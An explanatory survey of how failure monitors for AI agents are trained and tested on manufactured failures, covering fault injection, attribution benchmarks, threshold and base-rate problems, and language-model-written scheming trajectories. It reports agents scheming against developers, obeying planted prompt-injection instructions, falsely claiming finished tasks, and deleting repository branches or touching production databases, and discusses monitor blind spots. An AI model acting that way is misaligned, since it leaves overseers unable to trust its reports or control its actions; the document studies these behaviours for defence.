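# Training AI Failure Monitors on Synthetic Injected Failures

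## What a failure monitor is and why its training failures are manufactured

A failure monitor is a program that reads an AI system's actions or internal computations and flags apparent failures. Many of the systems that need one are agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, calling software tools such as a file reader or a calculator and acting on the results. Building or testing a monitor requires examples of failure, and real ones are hard to find, so developers create failures on purpose. The central question is when a monitor that succeeds on these manufactured failures will also succeed on others.

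An agent totaling a company's supplier invoices for March might list the files in a folder, open twelve invoices one after another, pass the amounts to a calculator and report the sum. But it may open the same invoice over and over. The file reader may return an error that makes the next calls fail. The agent may start drafting letters to suppliers instead. It may fail to open the ninth invoice and make up an amount, or it may accept a garbled file as if nothing were wrong. These five kinds of failure, called failure modes, follow the list in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026): looping, cascading tool errors, goal drift, fabricated results and silently absorbed corruption.

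### What a monitor reads

The fullest outside record of a run is its trajectory, which lists the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave trajectories to language models and asked for a score from 1 to 10 for suspicion of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the agent's developers want. They first removed the agent's private reasoning from the trajectories, because it can misrepresent what drives the behaviour and future models may not write it out at all.

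Telemetry contains less information and takes much less computation to process. In the basic version that Dubey uses, every step of a run becomes a list of 43 numbers. Thirty-two encode the text of the step, four measure how uncertain the model was about the words it produced, and the other seven cover the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. If the invoice agent got stuck on one file, its telemetry would repeat nearly the same list. Producing and scoring these numbers takes under a millisecond per step.

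Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally on the way from its input to its output. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their target is a harmful request and not a failure of the model, but the mechanism carries over. At one middle layer the model holds a vector x_j for each word fragment j of a text. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector w and averages over the n fragments:

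score = (1/n) · Σ (w · x_j)

Training chooses w and a constant offset so that examples labeled "harmful" score high and the rest score low. Using a second language model of similar capability to read everything the first one does could double the cost of running the system, whereas the probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. However, only someone who has the model's weights can read its activations. Dubey concedes that activations work better than telemetry when they are available, and offers telemetry for people without access to them.

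### From score to alarm

The monitor flags every run that scores above a threshold. Dubey's method for choosing the threshold is typical. It scores a batch of healthy runs that weren't used to build the monitor, records each run's highest score at any step, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those peaks, called the false-alarm budget, exceeds it. With 200 healthy invoice runs and a budget of 5%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest peaks. The detection rate is the share of failed runs that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags. The false-alarm rate on new runs can differ from the budget, because the threshold was set using only the old runs.

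A monitor's false alarm rate can be much higher per run than per check. Suppose a monitor checks a run n times, and each check has probability p of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, a healthy run triggers at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that when p = 5%, this probability is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. A monitor with a low false alarm rate per check could therefore interrupt most of the healthy invoice runs. Gao also shows that one needs at least 59 independent healthy runs to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of healthy runs will set off the alarm, because 0.95^59 is the first power of 0.95 to fall below 0.05. With fewer runs, even setting the threshold at the highest healthy score doesn't provide that confidence.

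Researchers often report a measure that needs no threshold at all. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random failed example scores above a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the failed example and S⁻ that of the healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions.

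That result needs some care because the AUROC refers to single runs, whereas each case pools ten attempts at one task, and Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion. But a milder gap appears on a benchmark of high-stakes requests, where every request counts once. There, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the high-stakes requests at the 5% setting. Storf and colleagues address the problem by measuring only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%. They rescale this partial AUROC so that a perfect monitor gets 1.0 and a random one gets 0.1.

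Even a well-chosen threshold can become unsuitable when the language model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes how ordinary updates shift a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUROC.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose that one invoice run in 1,000 fails, and that the monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. On average, 1,000 runs will produce 0.9 true alarms and 0.05 × 999, or about 50, false ones. Under 2% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer who opens every flagged run will look at more than 50 runs for each failure found.

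Better detection hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every failure, the share of real alarms would still be just under 2%. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a detector. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still saw no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate means.

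The same monitor looks very different when failures are common:

| Failed runs per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Test sets often look like the last row. Storf and colleagues, for instance, made all their datasets half scheming and half benign. AUROC does not depend on the mix, but the share of alarms that are real would be much lower in use than on such a test.

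### Injected and organic failures

An injected failure is one that someone creates on purpose, by altering a run or fabricating one, so its label is already known. An organic failure is one that nobody caused for training or testing. The procedure that produces injected failures is called the generator. For the invoice agent, a script could replace the text of invoice nine with gibberish in the record of a successful run. A language model could write an entire false run, or a simulator could produce telemetry without running the agent.

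An injected failure can be real. Storf and colleagues tested their monitors on agents that worked with real code in closed-off computing environments, and a program confirmed at the end that the harm had taken place. These failures were injected rather than organic because the researchers had secretly assigned the harmful task to the agent.

Two properties of a generator matter most: coverage and severity. Coverage is the share of the failure modes occurring in use that the generator produces. A stricter definition counts the modes that its output teaches the monitor to catch. A generator that makes only loops and garbled invoices produces two of the five modes listed for the invoice agent. Severity is how far and how fast a failure moves the monitored signals away from healthy behaviour, not how much harm it does. An agent that opens one invoice forty times disturbs its telemetry greatly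 but wastes only a few minutes. If it misreads a decimal point, its telemetry may look entirely healthy even though the company pays ten times what it owes.

Monitors differ in how much they depend on manufactured failures. A supervised monitor learns from both healthy and failed examples, as the DeepMind probes learn from harmless and harmful requests. A one-class monitor learns from healthy examples only and flags departures from them. Dubey's main monitor is one-class. It learns to predict the next step's telemetry from the steps before it, and a run becomes suspect as the prediction errors accumulate. It needs failures only for testing, and Dubey injects them for that purpose.

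A badly made failure in the training data damages the monitor itself, because the monitor learns the failure's peculiarities. In test data, it only distorts the estimate of how good the monitor is. If the same generator produces both sets, the test will not reveal the damage, because the test failures share those peculiarities.

In practice the separation is often less clear. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, survey manufactured examples in anomaly detection, the study of data points that deviate from the normal. Two common uses are training a supervised classifier and tuning the settings of a one-class detector, whose error rate is hard to estimate without outliers to test on. Neither use clearly outperformed the other in their experiments. Storf and colleagues mostly left the language models behind their monitors unchanged but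 used synthetic failures to choose and refine the prompts, so the generator still influenced the monitors.

### Why developers manufacture failures

The most obvious reason to manufacture training failures is that real ones are rare. Storf and colleagues built their monitors with about 1,000 synthetic examples of scheming. If one run in 1,000 failed, a developer would have to collect a million runs to find as many organic examples, and would still have to recognise them. Dubey found only two cases of fabricated inputs in 175 organic runs, and some failure modes occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of well-behaved models.

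Some failures are common, though. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have completed a task when they have not. On one benchmark, these false claims made up 3% of failures in a telecom setting and 45–48% in others. When a failure is this common, at least on benchmarks, a developer can collect many organic examples and has less reason to manufacture them.

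Labeling failures also takes a lot of time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours tracing failures in agent logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts needed about 346 hours in total to label 289 runs, with each expert spending roughly half an hour on each of the longer ones. Even experts sometimes disagree. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts independently named the component that caused a failure and the step where it began. Their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

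These figures concern where a failure started, which is hard to determine. Whether a run failed at all can be much easier to establish. For the invoice agent, a short program can add up the amounts again. But a monitor meant to raise the alarm early has to identify the onset, the step at which the failure begins, and injection has an advantage here. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes introducing a fault into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. Its developers knew the decisive step because they had put the fault there.

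The last reason for manufacturing failures is that the most dangerous ones may not have happened yet. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) made this point about strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argued that researchers could not properly test a detector for it because they lacked examples they could confidently label deceptive or honest. They thought it quite possible that the models of late 2025 did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

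Examples of deception are harder to manufacture than they seem, because a model instructed to deceive may only be role-playing, which puts the label "deceptive" in doubt. The invoice agent's failures are easy to label because its total is either right or wrong. A major advantage of injected failures is that researchers can label them without having to annotate them afterward, but this advantage is weakest for the failures that worry people most.

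Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether a detector built on simple cases will work on serious ones, though they do not claim that it must fail. Storf and colleagues are more hopeful. Their monitors, chosen on synthetic runs alone, detected scheming in the more realistic environments, and they infer that developers need not wait for failures in deployment before guarding against them. The result is encouraging, but the failures in those environments were injected too. It shows that a monitor chosen on one generator's failures can catch another's, but does not show that it will catch a failure nobody planned.

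## Injecting faults into recorded and running agents

A developer who has few failed runs but many successful ones can create more failures by adding errors to the successful runs. Suppose the invoice agent totaled March's invoices correctly in fourteen steps, reading an invoice for $1,240 at step 9. A script changes that amount to $12,400 and lets the agent continue from there. The agent reports a wrong total, and a program that checks it against the correct total marks the run as failed. The developer knows exactly where the error was introduced. Most of the run is also genuine, which isn't true of a failed run written entirely by a language model.

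The agent continues the run after the fault is injected so that the altered invoice can affect its later steps. If the script only edited the record, those steps would still come from an agent that had read $1,240, and the final total would be right despite the altered invoice. The agent recovers from some faults as it continues. For example, it might compare its total with the company's ledger, notice the mismatch and reread the file. The task then succeeds, and the developer discards the run.

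Much of the work on this technique concerns failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. It deals mostly with multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles share a task. Attribution is narrower than monitoring because the model sees only failed runs, so its scores don't measure false alarms. But people have labeled naturally occurring failures in the same format, so researchers can test whether a model trained on injected failures can diagnose natural ones.

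### Why the label comes with the fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* supplies the usual definition of the responsible step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The action at step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ′ is the run that results from correcting that action and adjusting what follows. If several steps qualify, the earliest one gets the blame.

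Injection applies this definition in reverse. It starts from a successful run, so Z(τ) = 0. The injector corrupts the action at step t, the system continues, and the developer keeps the new run only if it fails. Undoing the edit restores the original successful run, so correcting step t is enough to make the task succeed. The agent that acted at step t is therefore the responsible agent.

This argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the run would have succeeded again without the edit. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that solved a task once may fail it the next time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts, and the procedure tries harmless edits at five steps in turn, stopping at the first failure. There is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that one of those runs fails anyway, and the developer would then blame a step that did no harm.

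In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) guard against this by setting the agents' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixing the random seed. They start only from tasks the system solves under those conditions. The algorithm in *AgenTracer* tries randomly chosen steps and stops at the first failure, much as in the example, but it does not rerun the unaltered trajectory as a control.

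The other gap arises because the definition picks the earliest step whose correction would rescue the run, and a successful run can already contain mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent misread an amount at step 3 and caught the mistake in a final check at step 13. If an injected fault disables that check, the run fails. Correcting either step would rescue the run, so the correct label under the definition is step 3, but the injection label is step 13.

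### Breaking successes and repairing failures

*AgenTracer* combines fault injection with a method that starts from failed runs, and uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 for both. To break a successful run, DeepSeek-R1 writes a concrete change to one action. The prompt for coding tasks gives examples, such as making a function return nothing or duplicating part of its output, and prohibits vague instructions. It also instructs the model to pick the most critical step in the run, but the published algorithm picks the step at random. If the model chose the step, the injected faults will cluster at steps where a change easily makes the run fail.

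To repair a failed run, DeepSeek-R1 receives the log, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. It proposes a small correction to the first action, and the system reruns from there. If the task still fails, the model tries the second action, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled as the source of the failure. Because the model has the answer, its correction to step 1 could reveal enough of the solution for the run to succeed, and step 1 would then be labeled as the source even if it was fine. The prompt forbids complete solutions for this reason, but a strong hint could have the same effect.

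The runs came from six multi-agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Of the 4,655 runs collected, 2,476 received a labeled agent and step. The rest presumably include successful runs that still succeeded after every attempted fault and failed runs that no single correction could fix.

The next stage trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to read a failed run and name the agent and step. It used reinforcement learning: the model makes eight guesses about each run, and training makes the better guesses more likely. A guess in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is

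R = ½ · exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2) + ½ · [correct agent],

where t̂ is the guessed step, t* is the labeled one, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent is right and 0 if not. With the right agent, the exact step earns 1, a miss by one step earns 0.80 and a miss by two earns 0.57. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when exact hits are rare.

### Planning errors by type

Kong and colleagues start with an injection plan that lists one or more agents and the types of error each should commit. As the system runs, a wrapper intercepts the chosen agents, and a language model called the manipulator either rewrites what an agent is about to read or replaces what it has just written. The manipulator sees the agent's role, tools and message history, so it can fit the fault to the task. It might add an infinite loop in a coding task or a plausible miscalculation in a math problem. If the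 task fails, the researchers keep the run and use the plan as its label, which lists the agents and error types but not the step where each error was injected.

The method produced 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error types come from MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley drew up in 2025 from more than 150 failures that had arisen naturally. It has 14 entries in three groups:

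| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification | Ignoring the task's requirements; overstepping one's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | Restarting finished work; proceeding on vague instructions without asking; drifting off the goal; withholding information; ignoring other agents; acting against one's own reasoning |
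| Verification | Stopping early; skipping checks; checking wrongly |

An injector can make an agent stop early, skip a check or overstep its role by rewriting one input or output. Making an agent loop usually requires interfering at several of its turns, which an injector can do with a wrapper but not by editing a single step. An agent can withhold information only if it has some that the other agents lack. Faulty checking is even harder to inject, because in a run that would otherwise succeed, the checker may have no error to miss. The injector then has to add an error as well, or make the checker reject a correct answer.

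All 14 modes appear in the dataset, from 1,513 times for acting against one's own reasoning to 2,310 times for ignoring the task's requirements. These counts cover the failures the manipulator tried to inject in runs that then failed, which may differ from the failures in the logs. For at least one mode, the manipulator's instruction doesn't match the label. In the vague-instructions mode, the manipulator is told to make the agent proceed without asking for clarification, but the prompt given to the tested models defines the mode as an agent giving unclear instructions to others.

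Kong and colleagues checked their labels against human judgment. Three experts who hadn't seen the labels classified the root error in 100 runs. The experts agreed with one another at 0.85 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the injected labels agreed with them at 0.81. This is reassuring about the modes on average, but the experts named only one root error per run. The runs contain 2.6 injected errors on average, so the check can't have covered the full labels.

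The taxonomy, at least in the form used for injection, has no entry for a plain error of fact. In one organic failure, agents had to find supermarkets within two blocks of a Chicago park. One agent assumed that a mile contains 20 city blocks, when the figure is closer to 16 or 8 depending on direction, and the system wrongly concluded that no supermarket was near enough. Kong and colleagues' model and the large models they compared it with all misdiagnosed this failure. An injector that works without a fixed list, like the one in *AgenTracer*, could easily plant such a mistake.

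### Scores on failures that people labeled

The usual test is Who&When, the dataset released with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 organic failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, which was built by hand. When the dataset appeared, the best prompting method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

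The model from *AgenTracer* does better than that. These are its accuracies when it has no access to the correct answer to the task:

| Model | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Algorithm-built systems: agent | Algorithm-built systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 39.5% | 3.5% | 60.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after *AgenTracer* training | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
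| Best prompted model in each column | 60.4% | 19.0% | 65.1% | 38.8% |

Training clearly taught the small model to locate steps, but it is less clear whether it beats much larger prompted models. Without the correct answer, the trained model leads on the hand-built system and trails slightly on the others. Scores on the hand-built system differ by multiples of about 1.72 points, which corresponds to 58 failures, so the trained model's lead there comes from identifying 12 steps correctly against 11. When the models are given the correct answer, the trained model leads in all four columns, but someone debugging a new failure often won't have that answer.

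The training data also resemble the test in some ways. They include runs from AutoGen, an earlier name for the library that produced the algorithm-built systems, and tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that also supplied many of the Who&When questions. The model had not trained on the failed runs in the test. When researchers passed the model's explanations back to three multi-agent systems for another attempt, performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%.

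Kong and colleagues report a sharper contrast between injected and organic failures. They measure micro-F1, which pools all runs and balances correct answers against errors of both kinds:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

Here TP counts faulty agents that the model names correctly, FP counts agents that it accuses wrongly, and FN counts faulty agents that it misses. The same formula works for error types. Their strongest model on average is a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to reproduce the injected labels:

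| Model | Injected failures: agent | Injected failures: error type | Who&When: agent | Who&When: error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.5 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 35.8 | 20.2 | 49.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 27.5 | 51.1 | 9.9 |
| Best large prompted model in each column | 42.0 | 23.5 | 55.6 | 14.9 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the agent score on injected failures but added 1.3 points on organic ones. The fine-tuned model names error types on Who&When barely better than random guessing, although those labels are less reliable because the researchers had another language model sort the annotators' written explanations into the 14 types. Kong and colleagues call the generalization to Who&When strong, which better describes some of their smaller models. For example, fine-tuning raised the agent score of one version of Qwen3-8B from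 27.8 to 45.5. But none of their trained models beat the best prompted model at naming the agent on Who&When.

Even the gain of 1.3 points may be overstated, because Kong and colleagues used their organic test set, Who&When, to decide when to stop fine-tuning. As fine-tuning went on, scores on injected failures kept rising, while scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. The researchers concluded that the model had begun to learn the style of their synthetic data, and sensibly stopped at two passes.

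### Single, local and decisive errors

Why would a model transfer poorly from injected to organic failures? One explanation is that injection builds certain assumptions into every example.

The most basic difference is that an injected failure starts from a successful run, so the agent could do the task, while the failures in Who&When come from tasks the system failed. Those tasks may be harder, and their logs are longer. Kong and colleagues found that a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) was enough for training on their own runs, but they needed 32,768 to fit more than 95% of the Who&When logs. Repairing failed runs, as in *AgenTracer*, partly avoids this problem because it starts from tasks the agent failed. It still misses any failure that no single correction can fix, such as a run in which the agent lacked the necessary knowledge at every step.

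Injecting a fault into one step also assumes that each failure contains a single error. The people who annotated Who&When often found mistakes by several agents and had to choose the most serious one, a decision they describe as sometimes subjective. The injection plans in *Aegis* avoid this assumption, and on one system they target an average of 3.6 of the four agents. But if a plan corrupts three agents and the task fails, the label attributes the failure to all three, even though one fault may have been enough to cause it. Rerunning the task with each fault removed in turn would show which ones mattered, but would take three more runs.

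Injection labels also assume that the fault lies where the injector put it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead places the fault at the point where failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and, two steps later, a fact-checking agent lets it through. The annotators blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. An injection label would mark the agent that made up the fact. Neither rule is wrong, but a model that has learned one will lose points on a benchmark that uses the other, even if it has traced the failure correctly.

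The requirement that the task fail also removes many examples. In *Aegis*, the share of planned injections that caused failure ranged from 76.5% for a structured debate between agents to 34.1% for DyLAN, a system whose agents interact in changing patterns. In the other cases, the system still produced a correct result. Those runs are useless for attribution but could be some of the most valuable for training a monitor, because a monitor in use will encounter many agents that slip and recover, and it should leave at least some of them unflagged. If a developer discards these runs, the monitor isn't trained to distinguish a slip from a failure.

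Incomplete logs may also explain part of the low score on organic failures. Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* concludes that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from such a record. The paper's own benchmark contains 220 organic failures with complete inputs and outputs. A prompted agent that could search those logs identified the faulty agent in 66% of cases and the faulty step in 30%. Without the inputs and the background information about the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. All five techniques compared rely on prompted models, so it is unknown whether complete logs would help a model trained on injected failures as much.

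### The case against fine-tuning on injected errors

Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, object to the amount of computation needed to fine-tune large language models for attribution. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model took them 8.8 hours, and adding reinforcement learning brought the total to more than 74. They also hypothesize that such models may overfit to surface patterns in the text or to the dataset's particular mix of failures. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the model scored 41.0 at naming agents on injected failures, far below the published 76.5. The cause of that gap is unclear, and could as easily be a difference in setup as a problem with the original result.

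Their alternative, AFANet, is a network with only 65,000 trainable parameters. It treats each message in a run as a point in a graph and links it to its neighbors in time and to other messages by the same agent. Several of its inputs measure how much a message differs from the previous one, from the agent's usual vocabulary or from the conversation as a whole. After about an hour of training, AFANet scored 74.2 at naming agents on injected failures, close to the best published result.

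On Who&When, AFANet scored 37.9, lower than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model, even though its settings for this test took into account that every Who&When failure has exactly one faulty agent. It did better at naming the agent and the error type together, scoring 6.9 against 4.0 for Kong and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues consider this the more important measure, but both scores are very low.

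AFANet learned from the same injected failures as the language model it was meant to replace, and its agent score fell further on organic failures. This makes the drop hard to attribute entirely to large language models or fine-tuning, and the injected data are a plausible cause. One of Li and colleagues' own experiments also suggests this. When they removed the inputs that measure departures from the rest of the conversation, along with some simple text statistics, the agent score on injected failures dropped from 74.2 to 65.9, but the score on Who&When did not change. Those inputs seem to help find the agent that an injector has tampered with, but not the agent responsible for an organic failure. They did help with error types on Who&When, so they do more than detect tampering.

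Across the models tested in *Aegis*, agent scores on injected and organic failures correlate at 0.71, which Kong and colleagues take as evidence that training on their data teaches skills that carry over. But many of these models never trained on the data, and more capable models tend to do better on both tests. The researchers also represented the meaning of whole runs as vectors and found that their runs lay about as far from one organic dataset as two organic datasets lay from each other. This shows that the conversations are similar overall, but a fault may occupy a single message in a long log, so a comparison of whole runs could easily miss differences between injected and organic faults.

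Reinforcement learning offers a better defense. When Kong and colleagues added it after fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 at naming agents on Who&When, up from 51.1 with fine-tuning alone, although its score on injected failures fell from 76.5 to 49.7. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering, trained with reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning, improved from 37.9 to 53.1 on Who&When but only from 34.6 to 36.1 on injected failures. Because it improved much more on organic failures than on the injected kind it trained on, it probably didn't just memorize what an injected fault looks like. It may have learned to reason more carefully about logs, or merely to finish its answer within the length limit, which it often failed to do at the start of training. Finishing more answers should have raised its score on injected failures too, so that is unlikely to explain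 all of the improvement.

The model in *AgenTracer* was also trained with reinforcement learning and also performs fairly well on organic failures. However, its training set mixes injected failures with organic ones that were repaired. Training a separate model on each kind and testing both on Who&When would show how much the injected failures contribute, but *AgenTracer* reports no such comparison.

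## Writing failed trajectories with a language model

Fault injection works well for errors that fit into one or a few messages of a successful run. Scheming is harder to add this way, because an agent with a hidden goal may pursue it throughout the run, and every later step has to be consistent with it. Instead, a developer can describe the unwanted behavior and have a language model write entire runs that match the description.

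*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes the trade-off. Running an agent in a real environment produces an authentic record, but tool calls can be expensive and someone has to build and maintain the environment. Having a language model simulate the environment or write the whole run at once is much cheaper, but the model may hallucinate. Suppose a model wrote runs of the invoice agent, and the invoices in the failed runs often listed items that didn't add up to the stated total. A monitor trained on these runs could learn to detect bad arithmetic in the invoices instead of misconduct by the agent.

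Storf and colleagues used cheap synthetic runs to build their monitors for scheming and saved the expensive runs in real environments for testing them.

### Starting from a definition

This approach follows *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers that block harmful exchanges with a chatbot. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language description of what the classifier should block and allow. A language model that doesn't refuse harmful requests then writes requests for every category in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The developers vary these texts and fine-tune a classifier on the results.

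A definition also has to yield harmless examples that nearly meet it. In the training corpus of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier of the same type, 35% of the 1.26 million prompts are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to what a specific rule prohibits, and 17% are ordinary. Without the harmless prompts that are close to a rule, a classifier could learn to block every mention of malware, including questions about how to remove it.

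A less obvious giveaway is the kind of user who asks the question. For the synthetic conversations in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had a language model invent ten users and required each to be plausible in both harmful and harmless conversations. If only obviously malicious users had asked the harmful questions, a classifier could have relied on the user's description and ignored the question.

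Storf and colleagues' constitution is a single definition of scheming, which requires both a conflicting goal and deliberate deception. They also leave out cases on which reasonable judges might disagree. These choices make the labels more reliable but exclude many failures that matter. In Anthropic's log of misbehavior by its own agents, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness. A generator that follows Storf and colleagues' definition won't produce mistakes like these as examples of failure, however many runs it writes.

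### Two pipelines

Storf and colleagues built two generators, STRIDE and Gloom. STRIDE starts with a scenario that consists of a setting, a task from the user and, for scheming runs, a misaligned goal. The researchers defined 77 settings, 376 tasks and 73 misaligned goals, and grouped them so that each combination makes sense. Many settings resemble current uses of AI, but some are futuristic, such as manufacturing self-replicating space probes.

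The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes the complete run in a single response, including the tool outputs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores how closely the run resembles the record of a real agent, from 1 to 10. If the score is below 7, Gemini receives the judge's comments and revises the run. Most runs pass within three or four rounds, and the pipeline stops after fifteen.

In an early version of this loop, the judge treated scheming as a sign that a run was fake, so Gemini removed it, leaving a harmless run where the researchers wanted a scheming one. Real agents rarely scheme, so a run that contains scheming probably is synthetic. Storf and colleagues fixed the problem by instructing the models to disregard the misaligned actions when assessing and improving realism.

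Gloom adapts *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025), a tool for measuring how often a model shows a chosen behavior. Bloom uses the environment to elicit the behavior from the agent, whereas Gloom keeps the environment neutral and instructs the agent to misbehave. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the agent and calls tools, while another acts as the environment and makes up what the tools return. They take turns until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, typically 15 to 20 turns.

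Before the simulation starts, the model expands the definition, devises tasks with suitable tools and writes several behaviors for each task, some scheming and some benign. A benign agent can receive instructions to be clumsy or make accidental errors, so that the monitor has to distinguish a mistake from a scheme. The two pipelines produce quite different runs:

| | STRIDE | Gloom |
|---|---|---|
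| Median number of turns | 12 | 10 |
| Median length in tokens | 4,500 | 21,800 |
| Median tool calls per agent message | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Where the scheming usually occurs | In a few tool calls | Across several steps |

Each pipeline supplied 1,000 runs. In a preliminary study, adding runs beyond about that number barely changed the ranking of monitors.

### Filters that share the monitor's blind spots

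Language models don't always follow instructions, so some runs that should contain scheming won't. If another model reads each run to filter these out, it is likely to overlook the same cases as the monitor, because both look for scheming using the same information.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 runs that actually contain scheming, and the monitor would miss 200 of them. If the filter fails to recognize the scheming in 150 of those 200, it discards them as mislabeled. The monitor then misses only 50 of the remaining 850, so its apparent miss rate falls from 20% to 6% even though it hasn't improved. Training on the remaining runs won't help much either, because the monitor would have learned the most from the discarded ones.

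Using a different model as the filter may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Requiring several models to agree has the same weakness. If eight of ten judges accept an example but three of the eight share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose errors are correlated, but no fixed rule for combining judges worked best for every pattern of shared errors.

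Storf and colleagues instead give the filter information that the monitor never gets. The filter receives each run along with the behavior the generator was instructed to produce, and checks whether that behavior occurred. This is much easier than finding the behavior unaided. For example, if the invoice agent was supposed to falsify the ninth amount, the filter can go straight to the ninth invoice.

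For STRIDE, the generator also lists the messages that contain the misbehavior. The filter checks that these messages exist and that the run matches its scenario. The researchers kept only runs with perfect scores on every criterion. Gloom's judge rates each run on 26 qualities, but selection depends mainly on whether the agent did what it was told. The judge is told not to lower a run's rating for behavior that is hard to notice.

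Labels taken from the writing instructions can be very accurate. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a language model wrote 1,287 examples for training activation probes, and a separate judge agreed with the intended label on 1,284. The pipeline also rejected texts that leaked the writing instructions, because a probe could have learned to recognize those instructions.

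Detailed labels are less dependable than safe-or-unsafe labels. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 agent runs, with safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and had people check every run. The reviewers changed the safe-or-unsafe label only five times, but they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm, affecting 129 of the 497 unsafe runs.

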